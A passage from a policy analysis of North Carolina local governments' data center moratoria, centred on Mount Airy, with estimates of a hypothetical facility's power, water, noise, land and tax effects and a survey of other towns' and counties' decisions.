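The moratoria in Charlotte and Rowan County support Mizell's argument, because both came too late to stop the projects that prompted them. In Charlotte, residents campaigned for a moratorium because of two data centers planned in the east of the city, but the one the council adopted does not apply to either project. In Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, residents objected to a 400-acre data center planned by Edged Energy. The county commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium, but the company had already bought the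 land and begun work, and its project was exempt.

Mizell's argument has no obvious limit, however, because officials could use it to pause any land use they had not yet studied. Douglas Welton, chair of Charlotte's planning commission, said the council would be unwise to halt development whenever something unfamiliar appeared (Fahey, 2026, *Data center pause highlights growth debate*). The case for an early pause is stronger when a city can point to a gap in its ordinance and a realistic chance that someone will use it.

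### Does a pause tell investors to stay away?

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, says moratoria harm the places that adopt them. Dan Diorio, who leads its work on state policy, told Carolina Public Press that a local moratorium signals that an area is "closed for business" to data centers and other large projects. Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, a business group, similarly told Carolina Journal that companies making long-term investments look for a clear and predictable path, and that rules that vary from place to place make it harder for them to invest.

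Local officials, including Hargrove in Boiling Spring Lakes and Hutchens in Mount Airy, reply that they are not refusing data centers. A better answer to Salamido is that an ordinance with no definition of a data center is also unpredictable. Boiling Spring Lakes' staff wrote that this gap left both applicants and the city uncertain. A company that spends money on a site expecting staff to treat its building as a warehouse risks having them disagree. A short pause that ends with written standards could make the area more attractive to a company that can meet them, but a pause that a board keeps extending, or that ends without new rules, leaves the uncertainty in place.

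Rob Nanfelt, who heads a real estate and building coalition in Charlotte, accepted that the city should study data centers and ask a task force for advice. But he worried, Fahey reported, about "the intentions of whatever the next step is." Home and office builders could reasonably share that worry if they saw the moratorium as a sign that the council was turning against growth in general.

There is little evidence on whether pauses on data centers deter other investment. In their published remarks, Diorio and Salamido did not name a company that had gone elsewhere because of one. Charlotte's council adopted its moratorium at the same meeting where it voted 10 to 1 to give $2.9 million in incentives to Averitt Express, a freight company, and $1 million to Capital Group, an investment firm. The incentives show that the city still wanted other businesses, but they are weak evidence that businesses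 still wanted to invest in Charlotte, since both companies had presumably made their plans before the meeting.

A proper test would compare investment before and after the pauses, in places that paused and in similar places that did not. There has been little time to collect such data in North Carolina, because most of its data center moratoria date from 2026. The scope of a pause probably also matters. Troutman, a town north of Charlotte, has a 30-month moratorium because it lacks wastewater capacity, and a halt for that reason could affect almost any employer that needs a sewer connection. By contrast, a city that has paused only data centers can still issue a permit to a factory owner.

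### Will the projects go somewhere else?

State Representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely, both Republicans, opposed moratoria in an April 2026 opinion article, though they wrote that residents' questions about energy, water and noise deserved answers. "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," they wrote, as Carolina Journal reported. They said it could be built in Virginia, Georgia or overseas, and warned that the jobs and tax revenue would go there too.

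Willis and McNeely's argument concerns the state's interest, which can differ from a town's. A project that moves from one county to the next is still in North Carolina. More than 30 local governments had adopted pauses by the summer, but the state has 100 counties and more than 500 municipalities, so most remained open to applications. A town that does not want a data center loses nothing when one goes elsewhere. Their argument is stronger against a town that would welcome the tax revenue, particularly if its pause is long. A company that has found a suitable site seems unlikely to abandon it over a 60-day pause, but might well do so over a two-year one.

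Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, doubts that local moratoria have much practical effect. Data centers need large amounts of reliable power, transmission lines, water and suitable land, and few places have all of them. If a place lacks even one, developers were unlikely to build there anyway. If it has them all, Sanders said, a moratorium may delay a project or push it into a neighboring jurisdiction, without reducing the demand for data centers.

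If Sanders is right, many small towns gain and lose almost nothing by pausing. But a pause may also push developers into neighboring areas, which gives those areas a reason to pause too. Yadkin County, which borders Surry County to the south, had already scheduled a hearing on a similar pause when Surry adopted its two-year one, according to WFDD. Mount Airy had the same reason to pause, since Surry County's first pause already covered nearby land.

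### Is 60 days too short?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, supports moratoria but would object to one as short as Mount Airy's. Its *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have a meaningful chance to hear about the issue and take part. It cites the 180-day pause in Coweta County, Georgia, as a strong example. Charlotte's 150-day pause would also fall short of the recommended minimum.

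Mount Airy's empty hearing partly supports this objection. A single newspaper notice a week ahead is easy to miss. Residents would have had another chance to speak before the city changed its zoning, but a 60-day schedule leaves hardly any time to write a second draft that responds to their comments.

North Carolina requires the planned work to justify the length of a pause, so a fixed minimum of 180 days fits that rule poorly. But a city that wants public meetings can include them in its schedule to justify a longer pause.

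The institute also praises Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. Opponents of data centers see Groton as an example of what a town can achieve with enough time, but a developer would see the outcome that Nanfelt feared in Charlotte.

### Changing the rules without a pause

A local government can also amend its ordinance while it continues to accept applications. Davidson County eventually did so, although its board had first asked for a moratorium. *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium* (Ford, 2026) reported that the commissioners were still split in late September. In October, after hours of debate and a heated public comment period, they adopted stricter rules and rejected the pause (Laissle, WFDD).

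More than three months passed between the board's July vote and its new rules. During that time, a developer could have applied and remained under the old rules. If nobody did, the county lost nothing by leaving applications open. But it could not have known in advance that nobody would apply, and the board's public debate gave any interested company plenty of warning.

A board that skips the pause also avoids having to defend it. In Forsyth County, a proposed moratorium failed around the end of September after the county attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*, 2026). Developers can challenge amendments too, but a city that pauses and then amends has two measures to defend instead of one.

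Whether a city needs a pause depends largely on how its existing ordinance treats data centers. In June 2026, Salisbury, in Rowan County, amended its ordinance at the request of the developer of a planned data center. The amendment allows developers to apply to build data centers within limits on size, noise and water use. The city had little reason to fear that the developer would choose the old rules, because it had asked for the new ones. If an ordinance already excludes data centers, a city can take its time over an amendment, because a developer would gain nothing by applying early.

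A city whose ordinance allows data centers by right has far more reason to pause but less freedom to change its rules afterward. Charlotte was in that position, and Welton told Fahey that the state's 2024 limits on down-zoning left the council with few options after the moratorium.

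## What would a large data center ask of a small city?

Mount Airy has no known data center project, so any estimate of the effects there is hypothetical. A 100-megawatt facility, at the small end of hyperscale, would probably use about twice as much electricity as all the homes in Surry County. The city's treatment plants appear to have enough spare capacity to supply the facility's water, even if it used the most water-intensive type of cooling. The city could gain a great deal of taxable property but few permanent jobs.

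Most data centers are far smaller than 100 megawatts. The City of Charlotte describes data centers as small as an IT closet in an office building. Durham County estimates that it has 15 to 20 data centers, most of them "enterprise" sites, which a company runs for its own use, or "edge" sites, which sit close to users so that apps respond faster. Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments in the Raleigh area, puts older hyperscale facilities at 20 to 50 megawatts. A 100-megawatt project would be enormous for Mount Airy but modest next to the AI campuses of 300 to 1,000 megawatts that utilities now receive requests to connect.

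### Electricity for a 100-megawatt facility

A facility that drew 100 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. Actual use would be lower, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and demand for computing varies. If the average draw were 80 percent of the maximum (its load factor), which is plausible for a busy site, the facility would use 700,800 megawatt-hours a year.

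According to Central Pines Regional Council, a 300-megawatt facility running around the clock uses as much electricity as about 250,000 US homes, which works out to 10.5 megawatt-hours per home a year. At that rate, the hypothetical facility would use as much electricity as 67,000 homes. Surry County has roughly 71,000 residents, or about 30,000 households, assuming 2.4 people in each.

The comparison still holds under more conservative assumptions. Homes in North Carolina tend to use more power than the national average because summers are hot and many homes have electric heating. If each home used 13 megawatt-hours a year and the data center's load factor were only 60 percent, the facility would use as much electricity as about 40,000 homes.

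Duke Energy supplies homes and businesses in the county, according to Surry EDP, the local economic development partnership. Surry-Yadkin Electric Membership Corporation, a customer-owned cooperative, also serves rural parts of the area. The utility's engineers would have to determine whether the lines near Mount Airy could carry another 100 megawatts. Central Pines Regional Council advises towns to contact Duke early and to expect a schedule showing how a project's demand would grow over time. It warns that a request for an extremely large load all at once is usually a poor sign of a developer's seriousness.

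### Who pays for new lines and power plants?

A customer of this size needs its own substation and perhaps a new high-voltage line. A utility can charge the customer directly for equipment that serves nobody else. The cost of power plants and shared transmission lines goes into general rates. The North Carolina Utilities Commission decides how much of that cost Duke may recover and how to divide it among households, businesses and industry.

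New data centers can therefore push household bills in either direction. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and its customers need 10,000 megawatts, so each megawatt bears $100,000. Data centers then add 1,000 megawatts:

- If serving them adds $80 million a year, the cost per megawatt falls to about $98,000, and everyone benefits.
- If it adds $150 million, because new plants cost more than old ones, the cost rises to about $104,500 unless the data centers pay the difference.
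- If the utility spends the $80 million and the data centers never open, the remaining customers pay $108,000 per megawatt.

Duke told investors in 2025 that its contracts with data centers include minimum payments, which would reduce the risk in the third case. That November, it asked the commission for rate increases of about 15 percent over two years, starting in 2027, and attributed them mainly to investment in the grid and power plants. Consumer and environmental groups argue that some of this spending is for expected data centers and that households will pay for it. They also objected to Senate Bill 266, a 2025 state law that changed how Duke divides its fuel costs among customers, because they expected it to shift costs from industrial customers to households.

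The two sides are hard to reconcile because a single investment can serve new customers, replace an old plant and make the grid more reliable. The effect on household bills depends on how much of the cost the commission assigns to each group of customers. City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), a set of slides from August, lists a proposed state law, Senate Bill 730, that would require contracts between utilities and data centers to protect residential customers from these costs.

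Mount Airy's commissioners have little influence over electricity rates. Duke charges the same residential rates across the territory of each of its utilities, so a household in Mount Airy would pay about the same whether a data center opened across the street or in Charlotte. A local moratorium can keep a substation out of a neighborhood, but residents would still pay any rate increases caused by data centers elsewhere in the territory.

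### Why estimates of water use vary so much

A data center has to move the heat from its computers outdoors. Evaporative cooling does this with water, which absorbs heat as it evaporates, like sweat. Closed-loop cooling needs little new water once the operator has filled the loop.

The term "closed-loop" can be misleading, however, because the sealed loop that carries heat away from the computers still has to release it somewhere. Some facilities release it through an evaporative cooling tower, which uses water continuously. Others use dry coolers, which blow air over sealed pipes. A city that wants to limit water use therefore has to ask how a facility would release heat from the site, in addition to how it would cool the computers.

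Basic physics gives a rough estimate of how much water evaporative cooling uses. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters, or 0.4 gallons. At an 80 percent load factor, the hypothetical facility would produce 1.92 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 760,000 gallons of water a day.

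The facility would need to draw more water than evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in the cooling tower, so operators drain some of the water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, they drain one gallon for every three that evaporate. That adds about 250,000 gallons a day, for a total of roughly 1 million. On a hot day at full load, the total would be nearly 1.3 million gallons. In cool weather it would be lower, because outside air can remove some of the heat without evaporation.

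People debating large data centers often say they use 300,000 to 5 million gallons of water a day. At the rate calculated above, 300,000 gallons would supply an evaporatively cooled facility of about 30 megawatts, and 5 million would supply a campus of about 490 megawatts. Much of the range may therefore reflect size, since older hyperscale sites fall near the bottom and new AI campuses near the top. Climate, load and cooling method also affect water use. The figures also differ in whether they are daily averages or summer peaks, and in whether they subtract the water a facility returns to the sewer.

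A data center with dry coolers could use as little as a few thousand gallons of water a day, for restrooms, cleaning and topping up the cooling loop. Central Pines Regional Council gives a range from minimal use to several million gallons a day.

The City of Charlotte notes that cooling designs that use less water tend to use more electricity, and vice versa. If dry cooling raised the hypothetical facility's electricity use by 10 percent, the increase would equal the use of about 6,700 homes. Generating that electricity may also take water, since many power plants cool by evaporation, though often in a different river basin.

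The Haw River Assembly, an environmental group, argues that floor area is a poor guide to a data center's effect on a river, because water demand rises with power use. That is right for facilities with the same cooling, and AI equipment uses a lot of power in a small building. But water demand also depends on the type of cooling, so a 100-megawatt site with dry coolers could use less water than a 10-megawatt site with a cooling tower.

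### Could Mount Airy supply the water?

Mount Airy has two water treatment plants. The city's audit for the year ending June 2020 reported that its system could treat up to 8.5 million gallons a day and pumped an average of 2.2 million. *Unaccounted-for Water*, a table of local water systems from the North Carolina Division of Water Resources, lists the city's 2024 intake as 2.84, apparently in millions of gallons a day. That figure comes from a city plan the state had not yet approved, and the state cautions that data in such plans may be inaccurate.

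If both figures are right, the city uses about a third of its treatment capacity. The hypothetical facility's 1 million gallons would raise average use by 36 percent, to about 3.9 million gallons, which is less than half of capacity. Demand would be higher in summer, when residents and cooling towers both use more water. If the city's own demand rose to one and a half times its average while the data center ran at full load, the total would reach about 5.5 million gallons.

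A 300-megawatt campus with evaporative cooling would be much harder to supply. On the same summer day, the city would need to treat about 8.1 million gallons, nearly all its plants can handle. A 1,000-megawatt campus would need about 10 million gallons on an average day, more than the system can treat.

Even with enough treatment capacity, the rivers and reservoirs could run short of water in a drought. A 2001 plan from the North Carolina Division of Water Resources lists a minimum release of 19 cubic feet per second from the city's Stewarts Creek Reservoir. The city has to let that much water, about 12.3 million gallons a day, flow downstream, which limits what it can store or withdraw when inflow is low. Before promising water to a data center, the commissioners would need to know how much the city's sources can reliably provide in a very dry year.

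The spare capacity is left over from industry. Morse (2010), in *Exploring Water Partnership Opportunities in Surry County*, reported that most large manufacturers had left the county and that several of its water utilities were struggling to cover their costs with fewer customers. According to the City of Mount Airy's accounts, the clothing maker Hanesbrands paid about $570,000 in water and sewer charges in 2011, a tenth of the city's total, but only about $54,000 in 2020.

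A data center could replace that income several times over. In 2020 the city charged large customers outside its limits $5.72 per 1,000 gallons of water. At that price, a customer using a million gallons a day would pay about $2.1 million a year. The city's water and sewer charges then totaled about $5.9 million a year. A customer inside the limits would probably pay about half as much, since sewer rates there were half those outside. Because much of the cost of pipes and treatment plants is fixed, the extra income could hold down other customers' bills.

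It would also make the utility dependent on one customer again. Central Pines Regional Council warns that a data center's water use could fall sharply if cooling technology changes. The council suggests take-or-pay agreements, under which the customer pays for a set amount of water even if it uses less, and charges that make the developer pay for any expansion. These protections matter more for water than for electricity in Mount Airy, because the city runs the water system and the system's other customers would bear the loss.

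Sewage capacity looks less tight. According to the city's audit, the system could treat 7 million gallons a day and averaged under 1.7 million, so 250,000 gallons from a cooling tower would easily fit. The concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals in that water could still require special handling.

### Noise

A data center's noise comes mainly from cooling equipment, which runs day and night, and from backup generators, which operators test periodically. The City of Charlotte cautions that noise varies with a site's design and surroundings. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that measures 70 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 52 at 800 feet. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly with distance. Doubling the number of identical machines adds about 3 decibels.

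Decibel limits can also miss the low hum that may bother people most. Ordinary sound measurements give less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them, but the hum travels well through walls and can be hard to ignore at night. Charlotte's staff were considering how to address humming in the city's noise ordinance.

A cryptocurrency mine opened in the early 2020s near Murphy, in Cherokee County at the western tip of the state, and neighbors complained of a constant roar from the fans that cooled its computers. The county had no general zoning that could have kept the mine away from homes, and its commissioners appealed to state and federal lawmakers for help.

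The Murphy mine is an imperfect guide to how a data center would sound. Cryptocurrency miners often use rows of exposed fans and light structures that do little to contain sound, while a cloud company can afford better insulation and quieter equipment. But dry coolers, which save water, also rely on large outdoor fans, so a rule that favors them may make noise harder to control. A city writing cooling standards would need to consider water and noise together.

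Backup generators can also pollute the air, since most burn diesel and release nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A 100-megawatt facility would need 40 generators of 2.5 megawatts each to cover its full load. Short tests release far less pollution in a year than continuous running would, so the effect depends heavily on whether the operator otherwise uses the generators only in emergencies.

### Land

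Central Pines Regional Council reports that recent projects average 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt. A 100-megawatt facility would therefore take 50 to 150 acres, which includes room for a substation, cooling equipment and a buffer from neighbors. The table uses the same acreage range for other sizes and assumes evaporative cooling and an 80 percent load factor.

| Maximum power | Electricity per year | Equivalent US homes | Water per day | Land |
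|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 7,000 MWh | 670 | 10,000 gallons | Part of a building |
| 20 MW | 140,000 MWh | 13,000 | 200,000 gallons | 10 to 30 acres |
| 100 MW | 701,000 MWh | 67,000 | 1 million gallons | 50 to 150 acres |
| 300 MW | 2.1 million MWh | 200,000 | 3 million gallons | 150 to 450 acres |
| 1,000 MW | 7 million MWh | 667,000 | 10 million gallons | 500 to 1,500 acres |

Mount Airy's largest industrial site is the 350-acre Piedmont Triad West Corporate Park, which Surry EDP's *City of Mount Airy* (2021), a brochure for employers, describes as certified "shovel-ready." That sounds more promising than the 2017 planning notes on the city's industrial stock, but the brochure is promotional, and the park already has a range of commercial and industrial tenants. A 100-megawatt facility could fit only if enough of the remaining land is contiguous, and a 300-megawatt campus might need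 more than the whole park.

The brochure also advertises the city's "abundant water, wastewater service and electric power." Data center developers look for all three, which is one reason to think a project there is possible.

### Property tax

Counties and cities in North Carolina tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, so a data center can add a great deal to a small tax base. The City of Mount Airy had about $1.15 billion of taxable property in 2020. A common rule of thumb is that a data center costs around $10 million per megawatt before the owner buys any computers. A 100-megawatt facility inside city limits, assessed at $1 billion, would have nearly doubled the city's 2020 tax base and added about 16 percent to the county's. The city would collect $1 million a year from it for every 10 cents of tax per $100 of value.

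Property tax revenue from computers is less dependable than revenue from buildings, because servers lose value quickly. If the owner added $1 billion of computers to the $1 billion facility, and the computers lost 80 percent of their taxable value in five years without being replaced, the total taxable value would fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. A city that had used the first year's revenue to hire police officers or cut its tax rate would then have a budget shortfall.

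Central Pines Regional Council gives mixed examples of the tax effects in other states. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers have added billions of dollars to the tax base, and valuations have kept growing. In parts of rural Nebraska, they produced more than 100 times as much property tax as the same land did as farmland. That comparison comes from a report published by NetChoice, a technology trade association, and farmland is a low baseline. Odessa, Texas, also expects gains, but much of the taxable value there is in equipment that depreciates.

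Incentives can reduce the revenue further. Google announced in 2007 that it would build a $600 million data center in Lenoir, a furniture-making city in the foothills southwest of Mount Airy. To attract it, the city and Caldwell County agreed to waive all of the company's property tax on equipment and 80 percent of its tax on real estate for 30 years. Google later doubled its planned investment to $1.2 billion. Lenoir gained a lasting employer, but most of the tax revenue that such an investment would normally bring will not arrive until the late 2030s.

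Far more developers are looking for sites now than in 2007, when Lenoir made its deal, so that deal does not show what Mount Airy would have to offer. Central Pines Regional Council recommends that towns judge a project on its merits before discussing incentives. Some developers approach local governments before they have signed up any company to use the building, and the tax revenue they promise may never arrive.

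### The state sales tax exemption

North Carolina has also offered data centers a sales tax exemption on electricity and on equipment such as servers and cooling systems. To qualify under the main version, a data center must receive at least $75 million in private investment within five years.

The 2026 state budget ended part of this benefit. According to the City of Charlotte, it eliminates the exemption for electricity bought on or after the date the bill became law, which would be July 7, when the governor signed it. Charlotte's slides list no change to the equipment exemption, which lawmakers have also proposed to revise.

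If the hypothetical data center paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual electricity bill would be about $49 million, and the change would add $3.4 million in sales tax at a 7 percent rate. The remaining exemption may be worth more in years when the owner buys computers, because the tax on $1 billion of servers would be about $70 million at the same rate. Exempting servers lowers the cost of building in North Carolina but does not compensate a town for the effects of a site.

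### Construction work and permanent jobs

Building a large data center can employ hundreds of electricians, pipefitters, concrete workers and others for a year or more. Mount Airy is 35 miles from Winston-Salem, so many of them could commute and spend much of their pay elsewhere. Local hotels, restaurants and suppliers would still gain business during construction. Central Pines Regional Council lists better regional fiber networks among the benefits, though homes benefit from a new cable only if an internet provider connects them to it.

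Permanent employment is much smaller. A data center employs technicians, security guards and people to maintain the power and cooling systems, but adding servers does not require many more staff. A 100-megawatt facility might employ 50 to 100 people, or at most one per megawatt. A small enterprise site can have more jobs per megawatt, since even a 1-megawatt facility needs staff.

Google said in 2007 that its Lenoir site could create up to 210 jobs, or one for every $2.9 million of planned investment. The following year it gave up a state grant that depended on hiring targets, which left the state without a way to enforce them.

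A data center with a staff of 50 to 100 would not have been among Mount Airy's ten largest employers in 2020. The City of Mount Airy listed Northern Hospital of Surry first, with 976 employees, and a care home tenth, with 130. NCFI, a foam manufacturer, had 210. Data center jobs may pay better than many of these, but a factory on the same land could employ several times as many people.

The city's past priorities favor a factory over a data center. In Surry EDP's brochure, Mayor David Rowe wrote that Mount Airy must keep looking for industries "to provide adequate employment for everyone." A data center would do much more for the city's tax base than for employment, so the commissioners would have to decide how much of the city's limited industrial land to trade for revenue.

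## How have other communities decided?

Dozens of North Carolina communities paused data center development between late 2025 and the end of 2026. Like Mount Airy, most acted before a developer had applied, but they usually chose a one-year pause instead of Mount Airy's 60 days. Some boards rejected or postponed a pause. Commissioners in neighboring Stokes County rejected one three days before Mount Airy's vote.

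*North Carolina Moratoria* (2026) lists twelve data center pauses in force at the end of April. Nine were for a year. The others were for 90 days in Brevard, 182 days in Kings Mountain and about eight and a half months in Wendell. Only Rowan and Chatham counties had a known active project. Officials in Gates County, Canton, Kings Mountain and Brevard had received inquiries or heard that developers were looking at the area. The town administrator of Clyde, a small town in the western mountains, reported no inquiries.

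Legal advice may help explain why so many boards chose one-year moratoria. In Clyde, an attorney told residents who wanted longer-term measures that case law and guidance from the legislature limited moratoria to about a year. The statute sets no such limit, but a board that heard this advice had little reason to try a longer moratorium.

The table gives the main decisions in order of the first vote.

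| Place | First vote | Length | Known project? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County | December 2025 | 1 year | No, but developers were exploring the region | Due to end in mid-December |
| Canton | February 11, 2026 | 12 months | Inquiries about a former paper mill | Runs to February 2027 |
| Apex | April 14 | 12 months | No, the developer had withdrawn | Runs to April 2027 |
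| Rowan County | April 20 | 1 year | Yes, but exempt | Runs to April 2027 |
| Fayetteville | April 27 | None | None reported | Council put off the question for 120 days, to late August |
| Durham (city) | May | 60 days | None reported | Extended in June, to May 2027 |
| Hillsborough | May 27 | 60 days | No | Extended in June, to May 2027 |
| Surry County | June | 60 days | No | Extended in July, to mid-2028 |
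| Charlotte | June 8 | 150 days | Yes, but exempt | Extended in October, to October 2027 |
| Davie County | July | 1 year | A 600-acre campus | Runs to July 2027 |
| Stokes County | July 13 | None | Yes, Project Delta | Rejected a six-month pause and approved the project |
| Mount Airy | July 16 | 60 days | No | Ended September 14 unless extended |
| Durham County | August 24 | 9 months | Small projects, exempt | Runs to May 2027 |
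| Davidson County | October | None | No | Rejected a pause and adopted stricter rules |
| Guilford County | October | None | None reported | Put off a six-month pause |

Canton's board of aldermen had the town's former paper mill in mind. People had asked about turning it into a data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a server farm, though nobody had filed a formal application. Residents worried about water, noise and heat, and about giving up the town's main industrial site for a use with few permanent jobs.

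In Davie County, southwest of Winston-Salem, Commissioner Mark Jones objected more to the size of a proposed site than to its use. Laissle quoted him as opposing "a 600-acre industrial campus of any kind" there, even one for making widgets. Research into data centers would not resolve that objection. If the land needed a rezoning, the board could have refused it without a moratorium. A pause makes more sense for commissioners who might accept a data center under the right conditions, or whose ordinance would allow one without a vote.

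Boards were still adopting pauses in November. Pasquotank County, in the northeast, halted data centers and cryptocurrency mines for a year while its staff wrote rules that could survive a legal challenge. Officials said state law probably prevented an outright ban, according to *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium* (Layton, 2026). Residents were divided, and some looked forward to the tax revenue.

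### Durham's two pauses

The city of Durham adopted a 60-day moratorium in May after residents raised environmental concerns, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day moratorium on data centers*. On June 15 the city council replaced it with a 12-month moratorium. A week later, the Durham County commissioners amended the local development ordinance so that they could also adopt longer moratoria, according to INDY Week's *Durham County moves toward data center moratorium*. They first voted on a pause on August 24, approving a nine-month moratorium 4 to 1. Both pauses now end in May 2027.

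Durham County exempted data centers of less than 100,000 square feet that use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators, according to WFDD's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026). Unlike Mount Airy, Durham has a reason for such exemptions, since it is home to much of Research Triangle Park, where nearly 400 companies rely heavily on data processing. Supporters told INDY Week that the exemptions were for a narrow set of companies whose plans were already under way.

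Commissioner Nida Allam cast the only vote against the pause because she opposed its exemption for smaller data centers. She did not object to the delay itself. She said it would cost a company only money, while a data center's effects on residents' health and finances could last a lifetime.

Commissioner Larissa Williamson doubted that the county could check whether an operator was using only the power it had certified, because the county had "no enforcement powers over the electrical usage." An inspector can measure a building, but enforcing a rule based on megawatts, like the one Greensboro was considering, would require a way to get reliable figures from the operator or the utility.

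Durham County's staff expected to finish a draft ordinance by December and begin the adoption process in January 2027. They were also helping the Central Pines Regional Council's working group write a model ordinance that other local governments in the region could use. Durham's schedule left four or five months for review, hearings and votes after the draft was ready, while Mount Airy allowed 60 days for the whole process, including drafting.

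### Charlotte extends its pause to October 2027

During the campaign that led to Charlotte's moratorium, members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near a data center that American Tower Corporation was building in the east of the city. One of them, Dana Alhasan, told Carolina Public Press that many residents had never heard of the project. Most speakers at a May 26 hearing supported a moratorium, and on June 8 the council unanimously adopted one lasting 150 days.

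Charlotte's development ordinance already defined data centers, which it calls "telecommunications and data storage facilities," so the council was reconsidering where to allow them and under what standards. Many smaller places paused because their ordinances did not cover data centers. Charlotte council member Victoria Watlington said that people had to agree on the facts before they could discuss good policy, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026).

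Charlotte divided the 150 days equally between research and rule-making. Staff would study other cities' rules and the effects of data centers until August 22, then propose any amendments by November 5. The city also set up a task force and commissioned a report on environmental impacts from the World Resources Institute, a research organization. The report describes what other local governments have done but does not recommend specific changes to Charlotte's rules.

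By September 14, three weeks into the period for proposing amendments, staff were already presenting Charlotte's council with a possible extension of the pause. The council held a hearing on October 12 and voted unanimously two weeks later to extend the pause to no later than October 18, 2027. District 6 representative Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option, according to *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026). If the pause runs its full course, it will last more than 16 months.

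Charlotte council members said they were waiting mainly for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). This is a risky reason to extend a moratorium because the council cannot control when, or whether, the legislature passes a law. The extension is easier to defend because the city also plans to hire a consultant to help write detailed requirements, and the task force will use the added time to settle its recommendations.

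Charlotte did not finish, even though it has far more planning staff than Mount Airy and gave them two and a half times as long. But its task was much harder, because its ordinance already allowed data centers by right and state law limits down-zoning. Mount Airy could have finished sooner if its ordinance did not allow them by right.

### Rowan County pauses everything except the project people opposed

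After two data centers were proposed in Rowan County, residents started a petition and a website and filled local meetings. On April 20 the county commissioners unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium. According to *North Carolina Moratoria*, the hearing notice limited public comment to one hour and exempted seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte LLC. The parcels appear to be the site of the Edged Energy project, which was already under way.

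Mark Ortiz, who helped organize the opposition, told Carolina Public Press that the people living closest to the site were the most worried about noise, heat and water. The moratorium could still help them if Edged or another company wanted to build on adjoining land, because the exemption covered only the listed parcels.

The second project, a data center for the Colorado company Flexential, was in Salisbury, Rowan County's seat and largest city, where the county's pause did not apply. Salisbury amended its ordinance in June to allow such projects, so the city and county made opposite choices within two months. Surry County and Mount Airy could have ended up in the same position without intending to if the city let its pause expire in September.

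### Stokes County approves its project twice

Stokes County had the largest known data center project among Surry County's neighbors. On January 12, 2026, its commissioners voted 3 to 2, against their planning board's recommendation, to rezone about 1,845 acres at Walnut Cove for Project Delta, a hyperscale campus proposed by Engineered Land Solutions. The commissioners also changed the county's zoning text to allow data centers by right on about a dozen other properties.

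The company promised 250 to 500 jobs and $20 million to $40 million a year in county tax revenue. But when the commissioners voted, it had not named a tenant, presented a detailed site plan or explained how it would deliver those benefits, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. The company planned to run the campus on its own generators, probably fueled by natural gas, until it could connect to Duke Energy's grid.

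Two commissioners gave different reasons for supporting the project. Keith Wood said he had been unsure until he heard a television commentator describe turning down data centers as "economic suicide." Rick Morris considered what else might happen to the land. The owner had earlier proposed a 633-acre solar farm there and sued after the county refused it. Morris thought a solar farm would be an eyesore that brought in no revenue. His argument is more specific than Wood's, but it depends on the owner winning that lawsuit or finding another way to build the solar farm.

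In March, more than a dozen property owners and two environmental groups sued the county. They alleged that the board had failed to notify all the affected landowners and had relied on false or incomplete information about jobs, tax revenue and noise. The rezoning included three acres belonging to John Wayne Fulks, who had not agreed to it, and left his home of 14 years on land zoned for heavy industry.

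The Stokes County commissioners voided their data center rezoning decision on April 13. County manager Jeff Sanborn acknowledged that the county had missed the legal deadlines for notifying residents. "It was an oversight," he said in WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026). The developer had to submit a new application.

The county then separated the general rules from the decision on Project Delta. Its planning board voted 6 to 1 to recommend a six-month moratorium, according to *What is going on with data centers in Stokes County, North Carolina?* (2026) by the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, a legal advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs. On July 13 the commissioners rejected the moratorium and voted 3 to 2 to allow data centers in heavy manufacturing districts. Commissioner Sonya Cox called a formal pause unnecessary and said the board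 would not let anyone rush its decisions on future proposals, according to WHQR's *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium*.

Cox had a reasonable point. The January rules would have allowed data centers by right on several sites, but the July rules require every developer to obtain a conditional rezoning, which lets the board refuse a project or negotiate conditions. The lawsuit therefore gave the county more control over future data centers, even though the same three commissioners supported both sets of rules.

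But the board will have few standards to negotiate from. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026) argued that the amendments lacked setbacks, adequate noise limits and provisions for fire safety, generators and water use. Engineered Land Solutions submitted its new application about a week after the vote. Because the state had just extended permit choice to rezoning requests, the company may be able to hold the county to the July text even if the commissioners strengthen it later. A six-month pause would have let the commissioners write those standards first.

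In mid-September the board reapproved Project Delta, again by 3 to 2 (WFDD, *Inside Stokes County's latest vote on the Project Delta data center*, 2026). The missed notices had delayed the project by eight months, two months longer than the moratorium the board had refused to adopt.

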